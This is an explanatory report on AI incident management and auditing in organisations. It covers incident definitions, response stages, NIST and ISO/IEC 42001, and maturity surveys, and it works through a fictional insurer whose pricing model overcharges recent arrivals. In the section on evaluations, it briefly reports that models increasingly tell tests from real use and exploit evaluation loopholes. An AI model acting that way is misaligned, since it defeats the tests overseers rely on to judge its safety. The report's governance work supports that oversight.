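# Incident Management and Audits in Organisational AI Governance

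## What AI incident management and audits are

AI incident management is the work an organisation does to prepare for, stop, investigate and learn from events in which an AI system causes harm or comes close to it. In an AI audit, someone independent of the work being audited systematically compares evidence about that work with stated criteria, such as a law, a standard or the organisation's own policy. Both concern providers, which develop AI systems or place them on the market, and deployers, which use those systems in their own work. For example, if a hospital buys an AI triage tool, the hospital is the deployer and the company that sold the tool is the provider, and one bad triage decision can lead to an incident at both.

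Incident management came to AI mostly from computer security, and auditing mostly from the checking of company accounts. Much of the difficulty in applying them to AI comes from the parts of each practice that do not carry over.

### Incidents and near misses

In the simplest sense, an AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, and a near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Two widely used definitions of an AI incident differ on whether near misses count.

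Definitions of an AI incident differ on whether near misses count. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, excludes them. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* gives the definition that its experts reached after more than 18 months of deliberation: an AI incident is an event in which AI directly or indirectly leads to injury or harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of certain legal rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to one of these is an "AI hazard". The AI Incident Database, a public archive that the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative maintains, includes near misses. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm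 to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part.

On 7 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi reportedly drove onto light-rail tracks in Phoenix, Arizona, and stopped as a train approached. The passenger got out, and the car continued along the tracks near another train. Nobody reported a collision or an injury. The AI Incident Database lists the event as *Incident 1541* (2026). Under the OECD's definition, it is a hazard rather than an incident, unless the car held up the trains enough to count as disruption of critical infrastructure. A robotaxi company's own incident count could therefore include or omit the event, depending on which definition it used.

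In one respect the database's definition is the narrower of the two, because Atherton and McGregor count a near harm only if something outside the system broke the chain of events. It is a near harm if a worker cuts the power to a robot that is moving dangerously, but usually not if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down. In late August 2026 a father in San Francisco said that a Waymo car had stopped within 13 feet of his two-year-old daughter after she fell in a crosswalk. Waymo said the car would not have hit her, according to *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley* (Maxwell, 2026). The OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi Deployment Raises Safety Concerns After Near-Miss in San Francisco* (2026) labels the event a hazard because no harm occurred. If the car's own braking kept the child safe, the database's rule would probably exclude the event. That rule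 may suit a public archive, but it would be a poor one inside an operating company, where managers want to know how often only the last safeguard prevents harm.

A definition that looks strict can be applied loosely. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that the monitor uses language models to label each news article about an event under the OECD's definitions, then gives the event the most common label. In October 2024, Sunil Bharti Mittal, chairman of the Indian company Bharti Enterprises, disclosed that fraudsters had cloned his voice and asked an executive in Dubai to transfer money. The executive recognised the fraud and no money moved, but the OECD's *AI Voice Cloning Scam Targets Bharti Executive* (2024) still labels the event an incident. The models labelled 11 of the 18 articles about it as reports of an incident, 2 as reports of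 a hazard and 5 as background, and several of the explanations for these labels treat an attempted harm as a harm.

Some of the confusion comes from different uses of the word "incident". In aviation, which inspired the AI Incident Database, an accident involves loss of life or substantial damage, while an incident only raises the risk of one. The database's *Defining an “AI Incident”* gives the example of an incident in which a small cockpit fire starts and someone quickly puts it out. The OECD uses "incident" for roughly what aviation calls an accident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) reports no consensus on the definition as of July 2025, and itself counts both harm events and near misses. Laws such as the EU AI Act set narrower categories. An organisation can settle the matter for itself by recording near misses as a separate category. Its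 figures are then easier to convert to either definition, and staff can report without first arguing about the label.

### The response cycle and what AI does to it

Incident response became an organised discipline after November 1988, when the Morris worm, a self-copying program, disrupted several thousand of the computers then on the internet. The US defence research agency DARPA responded by funding a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University. Security teams later divided the work into six stages. *AI incident response plans*, a guide from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), applies these stages to AI.

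In preparation, the organisation defines what an incident is, ranks the harms it can foresee, assigns roles and trains people. Identification means noticing a possible incident, whether through monitoring or a customer's complaint, and verifying that it has occurred. Containment stops the harm before anyone knows the cause, for instance by pausing the system or switching to a substitute. Eradication removes the cause. In the IAPP version, the system stays out of service until review and testing show that the same harm will not continue. Recovery brings a repaired or replacement system back into use, with a new record of its performance. The last stage, lessons learned, is a review whose results go back into policies and training, which is why people call the sequence a cycle.

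Dividing incident management into six phases is a convention. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) used four phases in its 2012 guide to computer security incidents, and its April 2025 revision organises the work under the six functions of its general cybersecurity framework. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) divides the work for the most capable AI models into four parts: preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and recovery and follow-up.

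Security teams designed these schemes for intruders and outages, but an AI system can cause harm without either. The Phoenix robotaxi was running, but in the wrong place, and nothing in the record suggests a break-in or a failed server. Automated alarms also often miss trouble in AI services. Yan and colleagues (2025) found that people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of production incidents in generative AI cloud services. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) take this figure as a sign of gaps in automated coverage.

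A language model may also answer the same question differently each time, which makes it harder to confirm that a fault has been fixed. With a conventional program, an engineer can usually reproduce a fault by repeating the input, then test the repair the same way. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in 500 conversations. If nobody has fixed the fault, ten independent test conversations will still miss it about 98% of the time. It takes about 1,500 test conversations to reduce the chance of missing it to 5%.

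Eradication is the step of incident response that fits AI least well, because it assumes a cause that can be found and removed. O'Brien and colleagues describe a fictional company that raises the number of requests customers may send to its model each hour. The change makes it practical to run agents, which are programs that call the model repeatedly to pursue a goal, and some users employ them for political destabilisation and the theft of trade secrets. The harm comes from the combination of the higher limit, other people's software and those users' intentions, even though the model is unchanged and no component is broken. The company restores the old limit, except for safety-critical customers it had approved beforehand, and lifts it only months later, after identifying the culprits and tightening its controls.

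### Audit, evaluation, red-teaming and monitoring

Auditing grew out of a different problem, which is that a company's owners cannot inspect its books themselves. Britain's Joint Stock Companies Act of 1844 made companies appoint auditors to report on the balance sheet. An auditor supplies assurance, which is an evidence-backed statement about how well a system or control works, meant for others to rely on. A financial auditor, for example, typically tests a sample of transactions and offers reasonable, not absolute, confidence that the accounts contain no material error.

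Internal auditing became a separate profession in the twentieth century (the Institute of Internal Auditors was founded in 1941) and expanded from checking accounts to checking an organisation's controls in general. Internal auditors may be employees or contractors, but they report to the board and are independent of the managers they check. An outside body conducts external audits for certification, legal compliance or public assurance.

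AI complicates auditing too. An invoice stays the same after it is issued, but a provider may update its model at any time, so an auditor's sample of outputs describes only one version on one date. The criteria are also newer. Accountants have detailed rules for recording a lease, but "fair" or "robust" may have no agreed measure until the organisation writes one down.

Audits are easily confused with the testing that surrounds them. A model evaluation measures what a system can do, or how it behaves, under set conditions. In red-teaming, people play the attacker and try to make the system misbehave. Monitoring is the continuing collection of data from a system. Some writers include training and pre-release tests in monitoring, while Sidhu and colleagues limit incident monitoring to systems already in use.

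At a bank that uses a model to screen loan applications, data scientists might evaluate the model's error rates for men and women, a red team might submit doctored applications, and an analyst might monitor approval rates each week after launch. An auditor checks whether the bank did all this as its policy requires and on the version now in use, whether the records support the reported results, and whether anyone acted on the bad results. The auditor may well rerun a test to get evidence. The word "audit" is also used for work that is closer to an evaluation by an outsider. For example, New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly "bias audit" of automated hiring tools, which centres on calculating selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity.

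The difference matters in practice because evaluations can mislead. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that reliable testing before release had become harder, since models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. An auditor who confirms only that an evaluation took place would pass a system even if it had recognised that it was being tested.

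### The three lines

Large organisations commonly divide these duties using the "three lines" model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors revised in 2020. The first line is the people who build or run a system and own its risks. The second line is the risk, compliance and security specialists who set policy, advise the first line and challenge its decisions. The third line is internal audit, which gives the board an independent view of how well the other two lines are working. External auditors are not part of the three lines.

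When a bank's loan model starts rejecting creditworthy applicants, the product team pauses it, the risk function checks the severity rating and the duty to notify, and internal auditors later examine whether the response followed the plan. Auditors could not credibly audit a plan they had written, so the bank has to divide these roles before an incident occurs.

The three lines of defence model has a mixed record. The UK's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded in *Changing Banking for Good* (2013) that the model had promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security" in banks. It found that responsibilities had blurred, and that risk, compliance and audit staff lacked the standing to challenge front-line staff. An AI governance team that cannot delay a launch would have the same weakness.

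### Where both practices sit in NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001

NIST published version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It is voluntary, and it sorts the work into four functions. Govern covers policies, roles and culture; Map, the setting of a system and what could go wrong there; Measure, the testing and tracking of risks; Manage, the decisions and actions that follow. Each function breaks down into numbered outcomes, and incidents recur among them:

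- Govern 4.3 calls for practices that enable testing, the identification of incidents and the sharing of information.
- Manage 2.4 calls for the means, and clear responsibility, to disengage or deactivate a system whose performance is inconsistent with its intended use.
- Manage 4.1 makes incident response and recovery part of the plan for monitoring after release.
- Manage 4.3 covers communication about incidents and errors, and the tracking of the response.

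Internal audit has no comparable place in version 1.0 of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework. The nearest outcome is Measure 1.3, under which regular assessments involve independent assessors or internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to revise the framework, but the stated aim was to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change.

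ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and processes through which an organisation governs its AI. The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, and outside bodies can certify organisations against the standard.

| Clause | Title | Main matter |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Context of the organisation | Scope of the management system; interested parties |
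| 5 | Leadership | AI policy; roles and responsibilities |
| 6 | Planning | Risk assessment and treatment; assessment of impacts on people and society |
| 7 | Support | Resources, competence, documentation |
| 8 | Operation | Putting the plans into effect; repeating the assessments |
| 9 | Performance evaluation | 9.1 monitoring and measurement; 9.2 internal audit; 9.3 management review |
| 10 | Improvement | 10.1 continual improvement; 10.2 nonconformity and corrective action |

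Clause 9.2 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires internal audits at planned intervals, by auditors chosen in a way that protects their objectivity. Clause 10.2 requires an organisation that finds a nonconformity (a failure to meet a requirement) to correct it, look for the cause, act on that cause where needed and check that the action worked. The standard covers incidents in less detail, mainly in Annex A, a list of controls that an organisation may leave out if it justifies the omission. Control A.8.4 covers a plan for telling users about incidents, A.6.2.8 covers event logs, and A.3.3 covers a way for people to report concerns. No clause sets out a response cycle, so a company that worked from the standard alone could have a diligent audit programme but very little guidance for staff responding to an incident.

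The requirements for audit and corrective action come at the end of ISO/IEC 42001, but the standard's introduction states that the order of its requirements does not imply their importance or the sequence in which to implement them. NIST likewise describes the actions in its framework as neither a checklist nor necessarily an ordered set of steps.

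## What must be in place before either can work

When an AI system causes harm, the people responding need to know within hours which system was responsible, who can stop it and whom it has affected. An auditor asks much the same questions months later and wants proof of the answers. Both rely on records that other people kept and decisions they made earlier, often for different purposes.

A fictional health insurer (the deployer) sells policies to individuals and sets the premiums with a model it bought from a software company (the provider). For each applicant, the insurer sends the model an age, a region and a medical history, and gets back a monthly price. On Monday 2 March the provider installs a new version, which treats gaps in medical records as a sign of poor health. People who moved to the country in the past two years usually have such gaps. They make up about 7% of applicants,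 and from that day the insurer quotes them about 18% more than comparable applicants, but nobody at the insurer has noticed.

### The foundations

Eight pieces of earlier work matter most to anyone who has to deal with this overcharge or audit the model.

| Foundation | What an incident responder needs from it | What an auditor needs from it | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | The system behind the complaint, and any others that use the same model | A full list from which to choose what to audit | Responders lose hours finding the system; auditors never reach the ones nobody listed |
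| Named owner | Someone who can decide today to pause the system | Someone to interview, who then answers for the findings | Each department assumes that another is in charge |
| Risk tier | How fast to act, and whom to wake | Which systems to audit first, and how deeply | A faulty spelling tool and a faulty pricing model wait in the same queue |
| Written policy and limits of acceptable behaviour | A threshold at which a complaint becomes an incident | Criteria | Staff argue over whether anything is wrong; the auditor can offer only an opinion |
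| Documentation and version history | What changed and when, and which earlier version worked | Proof that the tests covered the version now in use | Nobody knows which version is safe to return to |
| Logs | Who was affected, since when and by how much | Records to sample | The organisation cannot find the people it harmed; the auditor has to rely on staff's memories |
| Monitoring | An early alarm, and a picture of normal behaviour | Evidence that a control worked all year | Customers find the fault first |
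| Supplier contract | A person to call, and a right to data, fixes and older versions | A right to inspect, or at least to see the provider's test results | The investigation stops at the provider's door |

The inventory tends to miss systems that people do not think of as AI. *AGL-1* (Sure, 2026), a reference model for governing AI in large companies, counts it as a weak sign if a company compiles its inventory from surveys or ad hoc reports, and as a strong one if teams update it whenever they bring a system into service. At the insurer, a survey of the IT department would probably miss the pricing model, because the actuaries bought it and think of it as pricing software. A system's risk tier should depend on what the system does to people, so a simple formula that sets premiums belongs in a higher tier than an expensive chatbot that books meeting rooms.

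An owner needs to be named in the inventory and to have the power to make decisions. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, a 2026 review of five years of research, calls for explicit decision authority and observes that accountability becomes more diffuse as companies build their systems from other companies' models and data.

Limits of acceptable behaviour are the hardest prerequisite to write. In *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) describe how their audit firm turns a named risk into something an auditor can check. Their example is the leaking of personal data, based on published benchmark results for an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4. The testers put an email address into the model's context and then tried to extract it. With no further prompting, the model disclosed the address in 0% of trials. After the testers showed it one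 example of a model giving such data away, the rate was 51%, and after three examples it was 84%. On the firm's severity scale of 0 to 5, those rates score 1, 4 and 5, and the worst score decides the grade. The average rate, 45%, would hide how much the protection weakens when the model is shown examples.

The thresholds behind such a scale are judgements. Galdon Clavell and her co-authors start the top severity band at 60% when the user supplied the data in the conversation, but at 30% when the model recalls it from training, because the user then does not know about the exposure. They call these figures a first calibration. The insurer must make a similar choice. A usable limit would be that no group pays more than 5% above comparable applicants unless an actuary has justified the difference in writing. Somebody should set that figure before an incident, because afterwards everyone will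 know which figure would clear them.

What a log must contain depends on the system. The pricing model's log must record the inputs, price, time and version number for every quote. An AI agent's log must record far more. Sure lists the steps of the agent's plan, each call to another program with its inputs and results, and any human approval. In Sure's example, a customer-support agent retrieves a superseded company policy and follows it. An investigator who has only the final answer would probably blame the model, even though it did as instructed.

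Supplier contracts matter because many deployers expect the provider to deal with the risks. *Responsible AI in the Global Context* (Reuel, Connolly and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,000 large organisations in early 2024 and found that 88% thought the developers of the underlying models, rather than the users, were responsible for mitigating the risks of generative AI. A developer can hardly do that for a customer whose applicants and prices it never sees. The insurer's contract should at least provide for notice of new versions, continued access to the previous one, an emergency contact and a deadline for answering. A small deployer may not get these terms from a large provider, but it can still keep its own copy of everything it sends to the model and gets back, usually without negotiation.

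### The first day, with and without them

At ten past nine on Monday 13 April, a broker calls the insurer about two clients who are the same age, live in the same street and are in good health. One has a quote of €200 a month and the other, who moved to the country last year, has a quote of €236.

Suppose first that the insurer has all eight foundations. The call handler passes the complaint to the contact for AI incidents, who finds the pricing model in the inventory within minutes. It is in the high tier, the head of pricing owns it, and the current version dates from 2 March. The head of pricing pulls the logs. Of about 6,000 quotes since that date, roughly 420 went to recent arrivals, at prices 18% above those of comparable applicants. In February there was no such gap. The policy allows a gap of 5%, so this is an incident. Before noon she switches the model off and has staff quote from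 the old rate table. The contract gives the provider four hours to respond, and in the afternoon the provider confirms that the March version handles missing records differently. By evening the insurer has a list of the people it overcharged. It does not yet know whether the new handling of missing records is the whole cause, what it owes these applicants or which authorities it has to tell.

The harm had been going on for six weeks despite the foundations. The insurer monitored only its overall average price. An 18% overcharge for 7% of applicants raises that average by about 1.3%, and the alarm was set to go off at 3%. The monitoring would have caught the fault in March if it had tracked recent arrivals separately.

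Suppose the insurer has none of the eight. The call handler files the broker's call as an ordinary price complaint, with ten working days for a reply. The broker insists and gets through to the sales department. Sales staff believe the actuaries set the prices, the actuaries say the software does, and IT refers everyone to the provider. The provider's account manager says the company improves its model continuously and does not discuss individual changes. An actuary and a compliance officer spend part of the afternoon arguing over whether €36 is an error or the correct price of an unknown medical history, and neither can point to a rule. The insurer has stored its premiums, but not the inputs or the model version that produced them. Nobody is sure who could suspend the model, so it keeps running, and by evening another 14 or so recent arrivals have received inflated prices. The insurer can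 name only the broker's client among the people affected.

There is less evidence that missing foundations cause real incidents than the example may suggest. Galdon Clavell and colleagues call governance "the primary failure mode in real incidents", giving the example of a system that discriminated because no process required anyone to check its fairness before release. They draw on audits of more than fifty systems in twelve sectors but give no count of such failures. In *A Brief Overview of AI Governance for Responsible Machine Learning Systems*, Gill, Mathur and Conde (2022) describe a similar case at Zillow, an American property company that closed its business of buying and reselling homes in 2021. Its models had overestimated house values, and Gill and his co-authors put the loss at $569 million. They blame the removal of human checks, a lack of monitoring and validation, and the absence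 of an incident plan. However, they wrote from outside Zillow while working for a company that sells AI software. They also concede that it is unclear when Zillow noticed the problem, and an incident plan would have helped little before then.

### Research on maturity

A maturity model describes how an organisation's practice develops, usually in five levels from improvised to well established. Two recent maturity models for AI governance place most incident response and auditing practices near the top.

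Vorvoreanu, Heger and colleagues developed the *Responsible AI Maturity Model* (2023) at Microsoft. In 47 interviews, specialists and practitioners described AI work that they considered more or less mature, and the researchers drafted a set of dimensions from the answers. Then 56 Microsoft experts helped to revise the draft and write the levels, through 23 focus groups, 17 further interviews and written comments. Ninety people took part altogether. The published research paper, *Towards a Responsible AI Organizational Maturity Model* (2025), names the result the RAI-OM (responsible AI organisational maturity) framework and calls it an initial step.

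RAI-OM arranges its 24 dimensions in a pyramid. The base covers the organisation's foundations, such as leadership, policy and tools. The middle covers how teams approach the work, including whether engineers involve other disciplines early. The top covers the practice itself, including documentation, accountability and risk monitoring. Progress in the upper parts depends on the lower ones. Vorvoreanu and colleagues therefore advise against averaging the scores, since excellent tools do not make up for leaders who ignore the results.

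This scheme introduces incident management in stages. At level 3, an organisation has a structured way for people to report harms. At level 4, it also passes the reports to the relevant staff and deals with them case by case, and its documentation is good enough for an audit. A fully working response process comes only at level 5, along with a documented plan for unforeseen failures that includes rollback. The white paper tells organisations to meet all the criteria of one level before moving to the next, and adds that level 5 may not be desirable for everyone. An insurer that took this literally could treat a rollback plan as optional.

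Yet auditors also appear at level 1, the bottom of the same scale. In the dimension for identifying risks, an organisation at that level learns of harms only from outsiders, such as auditors, the media and new employees. So by Microsoft's account, an audit can happen before almost everything else is in place.

The framework's maturity levels reflect the opinions of experienced people, most of whom worked at one very large company. Nobody has shown that organisations at higher levels harm fewer people. *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022) notes more generally that the outcome of a maturity assessment depends on the quality of the maturity model, including its dimensions and rating method.

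In a survey by Reuel and colleagues, for example, researchers at Stanford and the consultancy Accenture questioned senior executives in February and March 2024. The executives' organisations had annual revenue of at least $500 million and were using or selling AI. The researchers gave each organisation an organisational score for processes such as governance, risk management and training, and an operational score for safeguards in actual systems, such as bias mitigation or red-teaming.

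| Level | Organisational maturity | Operational maturity |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Initial | 0.0% | 9.3% |
| 2. Assessing | 2.7% | 43.3% |
| 3. Determined | 25.0% | 40.6% |
| 4. Managed | 63.4% | 6.0% |
| 5. Optimised | 8.9% | 0.8% |

About 72% of the organisations reached level 4 or 5 for their processes, but about 7% did so for their safeguards. None reached level 5 on both. Reuel and colleagues see a gap between planning and execution and warn that organisations may look better prepared than they are.

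Some of that gap probably comes from the scoring. A company that is still rolling out its process for identifying risks gets 50 out of 100 points for it on the organisational side, but a safeguard that is still being introduced gets none on the operational side, because only fully working measures count. A company that had made equal progress on both sides would therefore appear to lag on the operational one. The questionnaire also asked about safeguards only for risks the respondent had called relevant, so a company that had overlooked a risk was never asked what it was doing about it.

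The survey has other limits, most of them acknowledged in the paper. Executives were describing their own organisations, which people tend to flatter. Smaller companies are missing from the sample. Accenture, which advises companies on AI, helped pay for the work. The data are nearly three years old, from a time when few companies ran AI agents.

In this model, companies at level 3 in cybersecurity use their existing security policies when an incident occurs. Level 4 includes an incident response plan specific to AI, and level 5 adds audits of models. The levels rank how developed an organisation's arrangements are. The survey did not follow companies over time, so it cannot show the order in which they build these arrangements or the order in which they should.

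### Whether they belong to a later stage

The claim that incident management and audits come later is partly right. An auditor needs criteria and evidence, and a company with no written limits or logs has neither. An incident responder cannot roll back a system if nobody kept an earlier version. It seems to follow that an organisation should build these foundations before adding the two practices.

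Some published plans follow that order. Gill and colleagues divide the AI life cycle into four stages, and incident response is the last item of the last stage. Sure's timetable starts with an inventory and risk tiers in the first 30 days and leaves shutdown procedures for agents until days 90 to 180. But the timetable is meant for organisations that already have AI pilots or early systems in use, so some of their agents could run for three months or longer before anyone had agreed how to stop them. Neither plan is consistent about this order. Gill and colleagues also want incident response worked out during organisational planning, their first stage, and Sure includes a way to interrupt agents in the minimum a company should start with.

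These plans confuse what a task depends on with when an organisation should take it up. A task has to wait for its inputs only if it needs all of them, in finished form, before any of it can start. Incident management can start earlier. To stop the overcharging, the insurer needs someone who hears of it and someone with the power to act. It does not need a complete inventory of its other systems or a maturity score. Harm can also occur before the programme matures. The new version of the pricing model began overcharging people on the morning it went live, and a bought-in system could do the same on its first day of use.

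Some missing foundations are also easier to make up for than others. In an emergency the insurer could name an owner in five minutes and write a limit in an afternoon, even if it did both badly, but it could never recover quote inputs it had not stored. That is a reason to begin with logs, although neither maturity model singles them out and Sure's timetable leaves most kinds of evidence record until the third month.

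The argument that an organisation must first set its own rules is stronger for audits than for incident management, but still incomplete. An auditor cannot check whether the insurer's prices stay within its limits if it has set none. But audit criteria can also come from a law or a standard such as ISO/IEC 42001. If the insurer has no AI policy, the auditor records that it fails the standard's requirement to have one, citing as evidence that nobody can produce the document. The board would still not know whether the prices were fair, but it would know why nobody could tell and what the insurer should put in place next.

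Such an audit should be small. An internal auditor could find out in a day or two of interviews that an insurer has no inventory, so the insurer would waste money by paying a certification body to discover it. A full audit programme, which samples logs and tests each control, is a later stage because the controls must first have been running for a while.

### The least an organisation needs at launch

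An organisation needs a contact point, someone with the authority to switch the system off, and retained logs from the first day it uses an AI system. A high-tier system such as the pricing model should have more, but even a company that has done no other governance work can meet this minimum.

The contact point can be one telephone number and one email address, provided someone answers whenever the system is running. Staff, customers and the provider should all be able to use it. Whoever answers has to know which system a report concerns and who owns it, so the company needs at least a one-line inventory entry for the system. For a low-tier tool, the IT help desk is enough.

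Authority to switch off a model means that a named person, or a deputy, can act without calling a meeting and without fear of punishment if the alarm proves false. That person also needs a fallback. The head of pricing can stop the model at noon because the old rate table still exists and her staff remember how to use it. Without the table, she would have to choose between overcharging some applicants and turning all of them away, and she might well hesitate. The easiest way to find out whether the fallback works is to use it for an hour before launch.

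Storing the logs would cost the insurer little, since 200 quotes a day at a generous 10 kilobytes each come to about half a gigabyte a year. Deciding how long to keep them is harder. The EU AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems, which include models for pricing individuals' health insurance, to keep logs for at least six months. A customer with an annual policy may not question the premium until renewal, so the insurer should keep its logs for well over a year. But the logs contain medical histories, which data protection law does not let a company keep indefinitely just because they might be useful. The insurer therefore has to restrict who can read the logs and set a date for deleting them.

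With only these three things in place, the insurer's response on 13 April would have been untidy. The broker's complaint would have reached the head of pricing, but she would have had no written limit to judge it by and no contract to hold the provider to. She could still have seen the gap in the logs, switched to the rate table by the afternoon and kept the list of roughly 420 names. The insurer could then have spent a week arguing over whether 18% was too much without adding anyone to that list.

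## Preparing an incident plan

On 13 April the insurer's staff had to work out whether an 18% overcharge was an incident, how serious it was, who should handle it and whether to stop the model. An incident plan is a written set of answers to those questions, agreed in advance. It should be short enough to read in an emergency, with the detailed steps for each system in separate playbooks. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 experts what the field of AI security should work on. The experts ranked incident response frameworks and playbooks third for cost-effectiveness, but did not place them among the ten most important projects.

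### What sets the plan in motion

The plan starts with a list of events that staff must report, which they must be able to recognise before anyone knows the cause. The City of San José's *AI Incident Response Plan*, a template for public agencies, lists falling accuracy, suspected bias, a broken human override, a system that stops working, suspected harm to someone's livelihood, and confidential agency data appearing in a public AI model's training data. The team lead then decides whether the event needs a response.

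The insurer can be more exact because it has written limits. Its triggers could be a price gap above 5% between comparable groups, a complaint that two similar people got different prices, a warning from the provider about the version in use, and any sign that its customer-service chatbot has shown one person's records to another.

The San José template takes its definition of a near miss from the AI Incident Database and excludes harms that a purpose-built safeguard prevented. If an underwriter whose job is to check quotes corrects an absurd quote of €2,000 a month before the applicant sees it, the template would therefore not count this as a near miss. The insurer should log such corrections anyway, since ten in a week would suggest a fault in the model. Near misses don't have to trigger an out-of-hours alert, so the insurer could reserve a full response for those that recur or would have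 caused grave harm.

### Severity levels

An incident's severity ranking depends mostly on the kind of harm, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are, whether it can be undone, and whether it is still going on. Three levels are enough for an insurer of this size. The system owner handles a minor incident within a few working days. For a serious incident, the incident lead is brought in within the hour and a lawyer the same day. For a critical incident, the lead calls everyone in the plan, including the chief executive, at any hour.

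| Event | Kind of harm | People affected | Can the insurer undo it? | Still going on? | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot wrongly tells a customer that her policy covers physiotherapy | Small financial loss | One | Yes, by paying for the sessions | Only if others get the same answer | Minor |
| The pricing model overcharges recent arrivals | Financial loss and unequal treatment | About 420, many of whom may not know what a normal price is | Partly: refunds do not help those who gave up on insurance | Yes, about 14 more people a day | Serious |
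| The chatbot shows 300 customers' medical records to a stranger | Loss of privacy, with a risk of blackmail or discrimination | 300, some with conditions they have told nobody about | No | Until someone cuts off its access | Critical |

The first severity rating is provisional because someone still has to search the logs for other customers who got the same answer. The subject of the question matters as much as the number of people affected. If the chatbot had wrongly told a customer that her policy excluded cancer surgery, and she had put off the operation, that one answer would be a critical incident. Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* similarly contrasts inaccurate medical guidance with inaccurate trivia.

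A less severe incident sometimes needs action first. If the leak and the overcharging came to light on the same morning, and the leak had already stopped, the head of pricing should switch off her model at once. This takes a few minutes, and every hour of delay adds one or two people to the list.

Published scales would rank these events differently. San José's top level covers both privacy violations and algorithmic bias, so the leak and the overcharging would tie. Its lowest level excludes anything that affects healthcare, so even the physiotherapy answer might not qualify as low-risk. *When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the scale in the *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (2025) from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance. The responder scores five kinds of impact from 1 to 4, and the highest score sets the severity. The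 five are the AI's performance, data, availability, reputation and finance, and the effort of repair. Harm to people outside the organisation is not among them. The overcharging would at first look good for the insurer's finances, since 420 customers paying €36 too much would bring in about €15,000 a month. An insurer that adopts this scale should add a sixth category for harm to customers.

The incident lead will have to set the severity level within minutes and with incomplete information. When in doubt, the lead should pick the higher level, since it is easy to send responders home if they aren't needed.

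### Roles and the authority to stop

| Role | At the insurer | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| Incident lead | Head of operations | Sets the severity level, hands out tasks, keeps one shared record of events |
| System owner | Head of pricing | Decides whether to stop the model and what replaces it |
| Engineers | Data team, with the provider's engineers | Make the switch, save the logs, find out what changed |
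| Legal | Company lawyer | Checks duties to notify, rights under the contract and what the insurer owes customers |
| Privacy | Data protection officer | Advises on whether personal data got out and who may read the logs |
| Communications | Press officer | Writes to customers, brokers and staff |
| Executive | Chief executive | Approves large costs or a long shutdown, and informs the board |

Everyone with a role in the plan needs a deputy, and the phone numbers should also be kept on paper. In a small company one person may hold several roles, but the incident lead should not also repair the system. Microsoft notes on its security blog that the lead need not be the deepest technical expert. Kumakaw, in *Expect the unexpected*, describes the lead's job at Google's trust and safety division as coordinating, communicating, controlling and connecting. Connecting includes noticing when one problem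 affects several products. At the insurer, the lead might ask whether the same provider also updated the claims model in March.

One person should be able to stop a system, but restarting it should take two. The head of pricing, her deputy and the incident lead can each switch the pricing model off alone, and the lawyer hears about it afterwards. *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project on AI security, includes a sample table of duties that involves more people in a shutdown. The incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, an engineer does it, and legal staff give advice. If legal advice has to come first, the harm continues until a lawyer responds.

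CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) sets out escalating interventions for AI agents. Senior operations staff may pause an agent after a policy breach, and the incident commander may halt it after a safety violation. Only the chief information security officer or an executive may order an emergency shutdown, which is meant for "existential risk". Companies commonly reserve major decisions for senior people, but they are also the hardest to reach in an emergency. It would be safer to let the incident commander order the shutdown and tell the executive afterwards. CoSAI also wants organisations to test the kill switches of their most autonomous agents every month or after each deployment.

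The fallback may have to last for some time. Brennen (2026), in *AI Incident Response Guidebook*, argues that every AI system needs a short-term containment plan before deployment, because finding the cause of a failure can take weeks. The insurer has three options:

- **Manual work.** Staff quote from the old rate table. If each quote takes ten minutes, 200 a day would keep four people busy full time, which the insurer could bear for a week but perhaps not for two months.
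- **An older model.** The February version showed no gap for recent arrivals, so it is a good substitute if the provider still supplies it.
- **Refusal of service.** This suits the chatbot, because customers can telephone instead. An applicant who cannot get a quote may go without health insurance.

A partial stop is sometimes better than any of these. Meghnagi and colleagues recommend graduated steps, such as cutting an agent off from one data source within minutes. The insurer could cut the chatbot off from customer records but let it keep answering general questions. Sending only recent arrivals to manual quoting would be a risky way to limit the pricing model on the first morning, because other people with gaps in their records may also be overpaying. By the afternoon, the logs might show that only recent arrivals are affected, which would justify it. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Approach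 Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) warns that organisations that can control a system but cannot see what it is doing tend to shut down too much.

### Reports from customers and staff

A reporting form should ask what happened, when, whether it is still happening and how to reach the person. It should not ask whether AI was involved, because customers seldom know that a model set their price. The San José template accepts reports from staff, contractors, residents and outside organisations, and CoSAI adds alerts from vendors. All these reports should go to the same queue. If three complaints about prices go to three departments, each department sees only one and may miss the pattern. Call handlers also need a few examples of what to pass on, such as a caller who says that a neighbour of the same age pays less.

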